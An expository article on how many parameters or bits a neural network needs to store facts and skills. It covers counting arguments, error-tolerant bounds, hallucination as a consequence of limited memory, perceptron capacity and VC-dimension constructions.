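# Lower Bounds on the Number of Parameters a Neural Network Needs for Its Knowledge and Skills

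## Parameters, bits and skills: what the bounds compare

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters. Programmers fix the layout of the calculation, and a training algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the errors, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce them. Everything the network learns, whether the date of a battle or the ability to add, is stored in those numbers. The list is finite and each number takes up finite space, so there is a limit to what it can hold. Lower bounds on network size quantify that limit by giving, for a stated task, a number of parameters or bits below which no network can do the task. Such bounds help to settle whether a small model could match a much larger one, and what a model must lose when somebody compresses it.

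### Parameters and precision

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits (zeros and ones), called the precision. Developers usually train networks at 32 or 16 bits per parameter, and often store the finished network at 8 or 4. A network with *P* parameters at *b* bits each takes up *bP* bits. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They would take up 44.8 trillion bits, or 5.6 terabytes, at 16 bits each, but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The parameter count alone therefore does not determine how many bits a network has to store information.

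### Probabilities, entropy and codelength

A language model is a network that predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the passage.

Information theory converts probabilities into bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one. The entropy of an uncertain quantity is the average of this figure over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

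H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The entropy of *M* equally likely outcomes is log₂ *M* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated random biographies for millions of invented people to measure how much a language model could store about them. Each birth date combined one of 12 months, one of 28 days and one of 200 years, all equally likely. That makes 67,200 possible dates, so the entropy of a birth date is log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits.

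The word "bit" here can mean either a slot in a file that holds a zero or a one, or a unit of entropy, which measures uncertainty. A date that the reader could have predicted takes up space in a file but carries no information. A lot of confusion about what networks store comes from mixing up these two meanings.

Codelength connects a model's probabilities to the second sense. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can turn any model's predictions into a code. The number of bits it uses for a piece of data is, within a bit or two, minus log₂ of the probability the model gave to that data. A model with no information about a person can do no better than to give each possible birth date a probability of 1 in 67,200, so the codelength of the true date is 16 bits. If the model gives the true date a probability of one half after training, the codelength falls to 1 bit, and the other 15 have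 to come from the parameters. At 99%, the codelength is about a hundredth of a bit. Training can also make the codelength longer: a model that gives the true date a probability of one in a million needs about 20 bits, compared with 16 for a model with no information about the person.

Because probabilities multiply along a text, codelengths add. Under an untrained guess, the codelength is 3.6 bits for the month, 4.8 for the day and 7.6 for the year, which add up to the same 16. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore sum the codelengths of only the tokens that carry a fact. An average over every word would be misleading, since most words in a biography belong to stock phrases that any model soon predicts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same subtraction to whole datasets of random tokens. It calculates the number of bits a model has stored as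 the entropy of the data minus the data's codelength under the trained model.

### Facts and skills

Here, a fact is an association that nobody can work out from other knowledge, such as the one between a person and their birth date. A skill is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs that follows a rule, such as addition.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this difference in a simple mathematical model. Every training example has a label of plus or minus one. A fixed rule determines the label for some examples, and a fair coin toss determines it for the rest. The training data does not mark which are which. The network is tested on the rule with new examples, but on the coin tosses with the examples it trained on, because learning other tosses does not help predict a new one.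 As everyday illustrations, they contrast the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" with the exception that turns "go" into "went", and addition with the name of the capital of France.

Whether something counts as a fact depends on what else the network holds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, each fictional person works for one of 263 companies, in the city where that company has its headquarters. Once a network has stored the headquarters of all 263 companies, the working cities of ten million people add no information. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, take 47.6 bits, none of them for the working city. Similarly, Morris and colleagues mention a training example in which the task is to calculate 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. Storing an arbitrary number of that length would take about 103 bits, but a network that can multiply doesn't need to store this one, so a correct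 answer alone is no evidence that the network has memorized it.

Two tables of the same size illustrate the difference in storage needed. Each has 100 rows and 100 columns, numbered from 0 to 99, for a total of 10,000 cells. The first is a multiplication table, so each cell holds the product of its row and column numbers. In the second, each cell holds a whole number drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 9,999.

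Each cell of the random table carries log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The cells are independent, so the whole table carries 10,000 times as much, about 133,000 bits. The multiplication table is the same size, but a 47-character line of Python, or 376 bits, prints all of it. This figure somewhat understates the length of the rule, because Python has multiplication built in and a more primitive language would need a longer program. (The length of the shortest possible program is the table's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general.) Still, the difference grows quickly with size. A 1,000 by 1,000 table of random entries below a million carries about 20 million bits, while the line of Python that prints a multiplication table of that size is only two characters longer.

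The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same comparison for addition modulo a prime *p*, where only the remainder after division by *p* counts. The table has *p*² entries, and a single shared operation generates them all. This saving is possible only when the entries follow a rule. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) compares two ways a network might store the connections of a graph: as a lookup table or as an arrangement of the graph's points in space. For some simple graphs with no redundancy to exploit, the spatial arrangement takes as many bits as the lookup table, or differs by a factor of about two.

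A neural network, like a Python program, can store the rule of multiplication compactly. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with 321 parameters on binary numbers of 2 to 6 digits. It then multiplied correctly in every test, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits. Even at 32 bits each, its parameters take up about 10,300 bits, less than a tenth of what the random table contains. However, the network received the numbers as a grid in which every digit of one was already multiplied by every digit of the other, and it applied its small rule thousands of times for the longest numbers. The parameter count therefore leaves out the part of the skill that lies in the layout and the running time.

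### What a lower bound rules out

At 16 bits per parameter, the 133,000 bits of the random table need at least 8,305 parameters. No training method can lower this number, because a smaller file cannot hold that many bits. The bound holds only if the designer fixes the network's layout before anyone draws the table. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a designer who knew the data in advance could write it into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. Their lower bound therefore concerns datasets drawn at random, and no such bound is possible for one particular dataset if the designer is free to choose the architecture.

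The bound doesn't guarantee that a network with 8,305 parameters, or even ten times as many, will learn the table. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained in the standard way on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% right. A larger network, with 12 layers instead of 2, also stayed below 1% when trained this way. They also trained another small network of the same design on examples that at first spelled out the intermediate steps, and gradually removed those steps until only the question and answer remained. This network reached 100%, so the networks that failed were large enough for the task.

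Training can also find the rule but use nearly as many parameters as memorizing the examples would take. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained the same family of small transformers on two kinds of table, one with random entries and one for division modulo a prime. With the prime 113, the division table has 12,656 entries, and the network sees half of them in training. Based on their measurements on random tables, memorizing that half should take around 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that mastered division, including the unseen half, were only slightly below this size. They must have learned more than a lookup table, which would not have helped with the unseen entries.

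A working network sets an upper bound, since the smallest possible size can be no larger than its own. Upper bounds often fall as people find smaller networks. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began with trained networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, produced by two AI coding tools. Other entrants reduced the record to 62 for trained networks and 10 for networks with parameters set by hand. Then an AI research agent, described in *Infinity Machine* (2026), designed a 5-parameter network in eight minutes, and the network passed all 10,010 test additions. These records don't show that addition needs as many as 5 parameters. They also don't show that 5 numbers are enough on their own, because the contest does not count the network's layout or a fixed signal that marks each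 digit's position. In the 5-parameter design, this signal repeats every 11 positions, which suits ten-digit numbers but would be an odd choice for anything else.

### Bits in the file, bits stored, bits required

A network's "size in bits" can mean three different quantities. The first is the size of its file, *bP*. The second is the number of bits about its training data that the network has stored. The most it can store is its capacity, and dividing capacity by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. The third is the number of bits that a task requires, which is the same for every network.

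When the data are random, a network that reproduces the table without error has stored at least as many bits as the table contains and at most as many as its own file holds. As Allen-Zhu and Li note, a network with 8-bit parameters can never exceed 8 bits per parameter. In practice, capacity is well below the file size. Measured capacity is between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), about 2 in Allen-Zhu and Li, and 3.6 in Morris and colleagues. At 2 bits per parameter, the random table would need some 66,000 parameters instead of 8,305, and a file of those parameters at 16-bit precision would be eight times as large as the table's content.

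When Morris and colleagues trained their networks at 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, the file size doubled, but the stored information rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They stress that these measurements are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best parameter values. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that short training and too little tuning held down the earlier figures. They also define capacity more strictly, as the largest set of facts a network recalls without a mistake, and count the parameters that represent the vocabulary separately. Published capacities can therefore differ because of how they are defined and counted, even when the networks are trained equally well.

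There are two kinds of minimum size for the random table. The minimum of 8,305 parameters follows from arithmetic and will not change. The figure of 66,000 rests on what training has achieved so far, and a better method could lower it. The multiplication table lacks even the first kind of minimum. Its rule has been written in 47 characters of Python and with 321 parameters, but nobody knows how much smaller either could be. Most of what people want from a network combines a great many arbitrary facts with skills whose shortest description is unknown.

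## The counting argument, with and without errors

The minimum of 8,305 parameters for the random table comes from a counting argument that works for any task with many possible versions. Suppose that one network layout must be able to compute any of *M* different functions, and that only the parameters change from one function to the next. With *P* parameters at *b* bits each, there are 2^(bP) possible settings. Each setting makes the network compute one function, so there must be at least as many settings as functions:

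2^(bP) ≥ M, and therefore P ≥ log₂(M) / b

For the random table, *M* is 10,000 to the power of 10,000, and log₂ *M* is the 133,000 bits calculated earlier.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, apply the argument to any procedure that turns a string of parameter bits and an input into an output, even one that no computer could run. The bound therefore holds for a network with any number of layers and any design. They also let the string be longer for some functions than for others. Because there are few short strings, fewer than one function in 500 can have a string that is ten or more bits shorter than log₂ *M*.

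In principle, networks can come close to this minimum. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) cites an explicit design for storing arbitrary facts, given suitable internal representations of the answers. The design's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as does the lower bound.

### The premises

The designer must fix the layout before the function is drawn, because otherwise the layout itself could encode the answers. Small violations of this premise weaken the bound only slightly. A designer who picks one of *A* layouts after seeing the function can convey at most log₂ *A* bits through the choice, so the bound becomes bP + log₂ A ≥ log₂ M. Picking the best of a million layouts therefore saves at most about 20 bits, slightly more than one 16-bit parameter holds. The choice of layout could replace thousands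 of parameters only if describing it took as many bits as those parameters hold.

The functions must also differ on inputs that the network can receive. Two functions that agree on every allowed input count as one. If users only ask about the first ten rows of the random table, the other 9,000 cells don't matter, and the requirement drops from 133,000 bits to 13,300.

The counting argument limits the number of parameters only if each has finite precision. With unlimited digits, a single parameter could hold the whole table, with the 10,000 four-digit entries one after another behind a decimal point. That parameter would have 40,000 digits and take up the same 133,000 bits. Some theoretical results show that few parameters can store many examples if each parameter is precise enough. In one that Adler and Shavit cite, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square root of the number of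 examples, while the total number of bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

Finally, the network must not look anything up outside its parameters. *Engram Injection* (2026) compares two ways of adding facts to a language model. The first trains an adapter, a small set of new parameters, on top of the frozen network. With a fixed amount of training, a single adapter recalled all of 20 facts, 88% of 60 and 39% of 150. The second stores each fact as a separate entry in a memory bank, and it recalled all 150. However, this still required storage outside the network's parameters, about 220 kilobytes (1.8 million bits) per fact.

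The intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers come from the question and the model's parameters, unlike the result of a lookup. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that a transformer needs roughly *N* parameters to memorize some sets of *N* items, with or without such steps.

### Why one table has no minimum of its own

The following line of Python is 77 characters long, which makes 616 bits:

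`import random as r;r.seed(7);print([r.randrange(10000)for i in range(10000)])`

It prints enough numbers to fill a table like the random one. They look random, but anyone who runs the line gets the same numbers. Replacing the 7, which is called the seed, gives a different table.

The counting bound for this table depends on which other tables the same layout must be able to hold. If it must be able to hold any table of this size, the bound is 133,000 bits. If it only has to hold the tables that this line prints for the first 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, the bound is 32 bits, or two 16-bit parameters. The table with seed 7 belongs to both classes, and also to the class that contains only that table, for which the bound is log₂ 1, or zero. The counting argument therefore gives a minimum for a class of functions, not for any single function in it.

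A table drawn at random almost certainly needs a long description. Once the language for describing tables is fixed, the chance that a table has a description at least ten bits shorter than usual is below one in 500. But nobody can confirm that a particular table needs a long description by inspecting it, because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. Applying the bound to real facts therefore assumes that they are about as unpredictable as random draws. This seems safe for the birth dates of strangers but less safe for capital cities, since a model that knows a country's largest city can often guess its capital.

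The argument gives weak bounds for skills. Multiplication is a single function, so its bound is zero. A family of related skills has a positive bound, but usually a tiny one. For example, if a layout must be able to add modulo any prime below 1,000, with the parameters determining which prime, the bound is 7.4 bits, because there are 168 such primes. The bound is large only for a class with an enormous number of members. Arbitrary facts form such a class, because every new fact multiplies the number of possible combinations.

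### Allowing errors

So far the network has had to get everything right. Suppose instead that there are *N* random facts, each with *K* equally likely answers, and the network only has to get at least a fraction *a* of them right. Each parameter setting still produces one list of *N* answers, but that list is now accurate enough for every possible set of correct answers that differs from it in at most (1−*a*)*N* places.

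Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, explain how to count these versions. There are about 2^(N·H(a)) ways to choose which answers are wrong, where H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability *a*:

H(a) = a log₂(1/a) + (1−a) log₂(1/(1−a))

In each wrong place, the true answer can be any of the *K*−1 others. Dividing the *K*^*N* possible truths by the number that one setting can serve gives the number of settings needed. Taking the logarithm and dividing by *N* gives a standard result of information theory:

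bits per fact ≥ log₂ K − H(a) − (1−a) log₂(K−1)

This holds whenever *a* is at least 1/*K*, the accuracy of guessing. For example, 100 facts with 1,000 possible answers each have about 2⁹⁹⁷ possible combinations of answers. If up to ten answers may be wrong, a single list of answers is accurate enough for about 2¹⁴⁴ of those combinations. The network then needs at least 2⁸⁵³ settings, or about 8.5 bits per fact.

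| Accuracy (K = 1,000) | Minimum bits per fact | Bits per fact if the network stores only that share, exactly | Minimum 16-bit parameters for a million facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.97 | 9.97 | 623,000 |
| 99% | 9.79 | 9.87 | 612,000 |
| 90% | 8.50 | 8.97 | 531,000 |
| 50% | 3.98 | 4.98 | 249,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 33,000 |

Halving the accuracy reduces the number of bits needed by more than half. A network that stores half of the facts exactly and ignores the rest needs 4.98 bits per fact, one more than the minimum for that accuracy. The difference is the H(a) term, which is the saving from allowing errors on any of the facts instead of fixing in advance which ones will be wrong. In theory, a network short of memory can therefore get more answers right by storing every fact imprecisely than by storing a selection of them exactly.

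An accuracy figure means little without the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no facts, the formula reduces to 1 − H(a), so 90% accuracy requires about half a bit per fact and 50% requires none. With 1,000 possible answers, 50% accuracy requires about 4 bits per fact.

Outside the case of independent facts, errors can make the bound collapse. Adler and Shavit give the example of a large class of functions that differ from each other on only one input. A network that always returns the same answer there is right on every other input, and it needs no parameters at all. Their solution is to count only functions that are far enough apart. If a network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, one setting can serve two functions only if they differ on at most 20%. So they look for a collection in which every pair differs on more than 20%, and the logarithm of its size is the new bound. For example,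 a network that must be able to match 1,000 inputs one-to-one with 1,000 outputs in any possible way needs about 8,530 bits without errors, and still at least 6,570 with 10% errors. (Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version that uses the probabilities a model gives to the right answers, and apply it to their biographies.)

### Facts the network saw but stored badly

A language model can give a false answer because it never saw the fact, or because it saw the fact and stored it too imprecisely. Wang and colleagues put both into one bound. Suppose there are *Q* possible questions with *K* possible answers each, and the network has seen the answers to *N* of them and has *B* bits to store them. Write δ(r) for the lowest possible error rate at *r* bits per fact, which is the previous formula solved for the error. Then:

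share of wrong answers ≥ (N/Q) · δ(B/N) + (1 − N/Q) · (1 − 1/K)

The left-hand term covers the questions the network has seen, and the right-hand term is the penalty for guessing on the others. In the example, there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the network has 160 bits of memory, enough to store 48 answers without error.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact seen | Minimum error on facts seen | Minimum error on all questions |
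|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the network is trained on more facts, its recall of each one gets worse, but its overall score improves. When it has been trained on all 5,000 facts, the best possible network gets about 845 right, while storing 48 exactly and guessing the rest would give about 543. To see how 160 bits can add 345 right answers to the score from pure guessing, the parameters can be pictured as selecting one of 2¹⁶⁰ lists of guesses drawn up beforehand. The best of so many lists agrees with the truth far more often than a typical one.

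Training is unlikely to find a code this good, and Wang and colleagues don't suggest that language models use one. They also stress that limited memory alone doesn't make more data harmful, because an ideal learner could ignore it. The overall score can fall only if something else goes wrong, such as new facts interfering with old ones.

Rules let a network answer more questions with the same number of bits. If each stored fact determines the answers to ten questions, the same 160 bits and 250 facts cover 2,500 questions, and the minimum error on all questions falls from 88.2% to 71.6%.

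Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on *Qwen3-8B*, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They invented names, assigned each a random digit, and trained adapters to recall the digits. An adapter's size is proportional to a number called its rank. The table shows the share of wrong answers, which would be 90% with random guessing.

| Facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
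| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

As the theory predicts, errors rise with the number of facts, and the rise starts at a larger number of facts when the adapter is larger. Rules also reduced errors, from 44.7% of answers with 8,192 independent questions to 9.1% when every ten questions shared one underlying fact. Rewording the questions increased the error rate from 5.2% to 19.6% in a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 2,048 facts.

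But these adapters had far more parameters than the counting bound requires. The 8,192 digits carry about 27,000 bits. Given the dimensions of *Qwen3-8B*, the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million parameters, more than 100 for every bit it had to store, and it still got 70% wrong. It saw each fact only 20 times in training, in two wordings over ten passes. *Engram Injection* warns that its own test of adapters cannot distinguish limited training from interference or a true limit on capacity, and the same is true of this experiment. The result supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show whether a shortage of capacity caused it.

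### Telling facts from false claims

Wang and colleagues generously assume that the network is given the list of questions it has seen and doesn't have to store it. Storing that list can take more bits than storing the answers. Identifying 50 questions among 5,000 takes about 400 bits, while their answers take only 166. A model that is supposed to say "I don't know" at the right moments has to store the list as well.

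A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents confidently as true. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory a model needs to judge whether claims are true. In their setting, a small number of claims, chosen at random from a vast range of plausible ones, are facts, and the model should treat the rest as false. The model has seen every fact, so it never has to guess about unknown ones, which makes the task as easy as possible.

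Another counting argument covers the simplest case, in which the model accepts all *n* facts and a share *q* of the false claims. Because facts are rare among claims, it accepts about a share *q* of all claims. The probability that it accepts all of *n* randomly chosen claims is then about *q*ⁿ, so one parameter setting can serve only that share of the possible sets of facts. The model therefore needs at least 1/*q*ⁿ settings, which takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact.

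A model that accepts every fact and has 2 bits per fact must also accept at least a quarter of all false claims. Each additional bit per fact halves that minimum share. Reducing it to 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and reducing it to one in a million takes 20. Allowing the model to reject some facts saves little. A model that accepts 90% of facts and 1% of false claims still needs 5.5 bits per fact. Guo and Li prove that a model that rejects every false claim but still accepts some facts needs a memory that grows without limit as the range of plausible claims grows.

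The main theorem covers models that give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The minimum number of bits per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of confidences for facts and the distribution for false claims. This divergence is the average of log₂(p/q) over the facts, where p is how common a fact's confidence is among facts and q is how common that confidence is among false claims.

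Guo and Li then ask which confidences are best when memory is limited and the penalty for an error is the usual one in training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right verdict. The only optimal solution gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false claims zero, and gives a share *q* of false claims the same confidence as the facts. This is because the model's memory can rule out only some false claims, and the model cannot distinguish the rest from facts. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a claim doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects these false claims also rejects every fact.

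Memory determines how many false claims pass as facts, but how confident the model should be in the claims that pass depends on how training weighs errors on facts against errors on false claims. With 2 bits per fact and equal weights, the best confidence is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, for the facts and for the quarter of false claims that pass. If training gives false claims nine times as much weight, the best confidence drops to 31% for both. A system that accepts only claims with confidence above 50% would accept all the facts and a quarter of the false claims with equal weights, but nothing with the ninefold weight.

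To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small transformers, with about 8,800 to 33,100 parameters, to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings. The models gave some false strings confidences as high as those of true ones. The divergence between the two sets of confidences was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' error rates. Guo and Li also trained adapters for the pretrained language model *Qwen3.5-2B* on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Their divergences were 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the adapters learn faster but did not measurably reduce the memory needed per fact.

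This is stronger evidence than the error rates of Wang and colleagues' adapters, because it compares the information stored with the minimum in bits. It doesn't show that large language models are as short of memory, because the middle-sized transformer had only one parameter per fact, while large models have billions of parameters. Guo and Li argue that little of this space is available for rare facts, since learning language and reasoning reduces the training error more and takes priority, but they have not measured how much is left.

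### Shortage of memory or a habit of guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model whose probabilities match real frequencies will have an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More parameters would not lower this minimum, because the problem is a lack of data.

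Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing is always the better strategy. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. With a nine-point penalty, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

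Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. This is correct, but Guo and Li's theorem implies that the system needs memory to recognize which questions are in its database. A few thousand questions would take very little, but a system with a small memory may not have enough for a great many facts. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also allows for such limits. One of their bounds rises when no model of a given design can separate valid statements from invalid ones, though the model in their example fails because it sees only the previous two words, rather than because it has too few parameters.

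The two accounts are therefore compatible, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines them. According to the paper, basic limits guarantee some hallucination, and grading that rewards guessing adds more. It is unclear how much each contributes in practice. If a model is making the best use of a memory that is too small, it can only reduce its false answers by giving up right ones, but if it has learned to guess, it should be able to drop many false answers while losing few right ones.

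Some evidence suggests that models can make fewer errors while recalling about as many facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. *o4-mini* answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. *GPT-5-mini* was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Engram Injection* reports a more direct but very small test. When "I don't know" examples made up 20% of an adapter's training, the adapter invented none of 8 answers, and its recall of facts that did not conflict with others rose from 93% to 96%.

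Other results fit a trade-off. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A shortage of memory would produce this pattern, but so would any imperfect method of detecting errors.

Model size also seems to affect whether storage is the bottleneck. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. Among the models tested, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly. When they reasoned first, they failed on 11% to 12%. Missing storage therefore did not cause most of the errors the largest models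 made on the facts in this test.

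## How many examples a network can fit in theory

Learning theorists usually treat parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits, so the counting argument gives no bound. Any limit must then come from how the network calculates its output. In the standard problem, a network has to fit *N* examples, each with an input and a yes-or-no label. Its memorization capacity is the largest *N* it can fit whatever the labels are.

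### A single threshold unit

The simplest case is a single threshold unit, or perceptron. It multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. The inputs are the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin that separates the yes points from the no points.

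There are 2^N ways to assign binary labels to *N* points. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how many of these labelings a linear threshold unit can fit. The result is usually dated 1965, after Cover's journal article. It applies to points in *d* dimensions that are in general position, meaning that any *d* of them are linearly independent, as random points almost always are.

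The proof adds one point at a time. Write C(N, d) for the number of labelings of *N* points that the unit can fit. Each of them allows at least one answer for a new point. It allows both answers if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point while still separating the old ones, because, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains, a slight turn either way then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labelings of this kind. Therefore:

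C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

With two weights, the unit can fit all 4 labelings of two points, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. In general, a unit with *d* weights can fit every labeling of up to *d* points and exactly half the labelings of 2*d* points. When *d* is large, the fraction it can fit drops steeply around 2*d* points. A unit with 1,000 weights can fit about 99% of the labelings of 1,900 points, but only 1.5% of the labelings of 2,100. Cover therefore put the capacity at two random examples per weight, which agreed with earlier experiments.

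This unit's weights have infinitely many possible settings, but those settings produce only 2^(2d−1) different labelings of 2*d* given points. The choice of weights therefore conveys about 2 bits per weight, however precise the weights are.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the same limit in 1988 by calculating what share of all possible weight settings fits every example in a random set, rather than by counting labelings as Cover did. Each new example rules out some of the remaining settings, and the typical share shrinks to zero at two examples per weight. Mézard (1989) derived Gardner's result with another method from statistical physics in *The space of interactions in neural networks*.

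Gardner's approach also gives the capacity for harder and easier versions of the task. If every example must fall on the correct side of the boundary by a margin as large as the typical size of the weighted sum, the capacity drops from 2 examples per weight to about 0.5. If the examples resemble each other, the capacity is higher, though still proportional to the number of inputs, according to the review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024).

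These figures are for the best possible weights, which a learning rule may not find. Gardner studied networks of *n* threshold units that store patterns, with each unit learning to predict its own state from the states of the others. With the best weights, such a network can store up to 2*n* random patterns. With Hebb's simple rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together, it can store only about 0.14*n*.

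### VC dimension

For larger networks, theorists usually use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A network shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labeling of the set, some setting of its parameters produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the network can shatter. A threshold unit with *d* weights has a VC dimension of *d*, half of Cover's capacity, because shattering requires the unit to produce every labeling, while Cover's capacity requires only half of them.

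If a network has a VC dimension of 1,000, every set of 1,001 inputs has at least one labeling that the network cannot fit. An upper limit on the VC dimension for a given number of parameters therefore gives a lower bound on the parameters needed to fit *N* arbitrary labels. But a VC dimension of 1,000 does not guarantee that the network can fit every set of 1,000 examples, since there may be only one specially chosen set of 1,000 inputs for which it can fit every labeling. The network can also fit a million examples if their labels follow a rule that it can compute.

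When parameters have finite precision, the counting argument applies, so the VC dimension can be no larger than the number of bits in the parameters. Without a limit on precision, the largest possible VC dimension depends on the kind of neuron and the number of layers. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that it is roughly proportional to W·L·log W, at any realistic depth, for networks with *W* parameters and *L* layers of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For threshold units it is only proportional to W·log W, however many layers there are.

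A network cannot have more layers than parameters, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows no faster than *W*². This bound still allows a very deep network to fit far more examples than it has parameters, so the lower bound for fitting *N* arbitrary labels is only about √N parameters.

### A million labels in a thousand parameters

Networks can come close to this bound by storing many labels in the digits of each parameter. Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that can represent any yes-or-no table. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it uses 33,002 parameters in 5,003 layers.

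Each row of the table becomes one parameter, a binary fraction whose 1,000 digits are the row's answers in order. The input specifies a row and a column. The first layer selects the parameter for that row, and the later layers remove its digits one at a time until they reach the right column. Besides these 1,000 row parameters, the network has 32,002 that select the parameter and remove digits, and those are the same for every table.

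The table contains a million bits, while 33,002 parameters at 16 bits each would hold only about 528,000. The construction still satisfies the counting bound because it stores the table in 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each.

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) extends this method from conveniently formatted inputs to any *N* inputs that are not too close together. The network first converts each input to a single number, keeping the numbers for different inputs at least 2 apart. It divides these numbers, in order, into about √N groups. For each group, one long parameter lists the numbers and another lists their labels. Given an input, the network selects the two parameters for its group, searches the first list for a match, and outputs the corresponding label. The network is only 12 neurons wide, but its depth and number of parameters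 grow roughly as √N.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that the long parameters are necessary. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of parameters times the bits in each must be at least *N*. A million labels could fit in 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits or 62,500 parameters of 16 bits, but not in 1,000 parameters of 16 bits. At any fixed precision, the number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of examples. The square-root law applies only if the precision grows too, reaching about 31,600 bits (9,500 decimal digits) per parameter for a billion examples.

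Even parameters with more digits would not reduce the number of parameters much below √N, because a ReLU network needs layers to read the digits, and layers need parameters. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) avoids this limit by using a formula instead of a ReLU network. The formula can skip any number of digits in one step, so a single parameter can encode a whole dataset. The paper uses this to question parameter count as a measure of a model's complexity.

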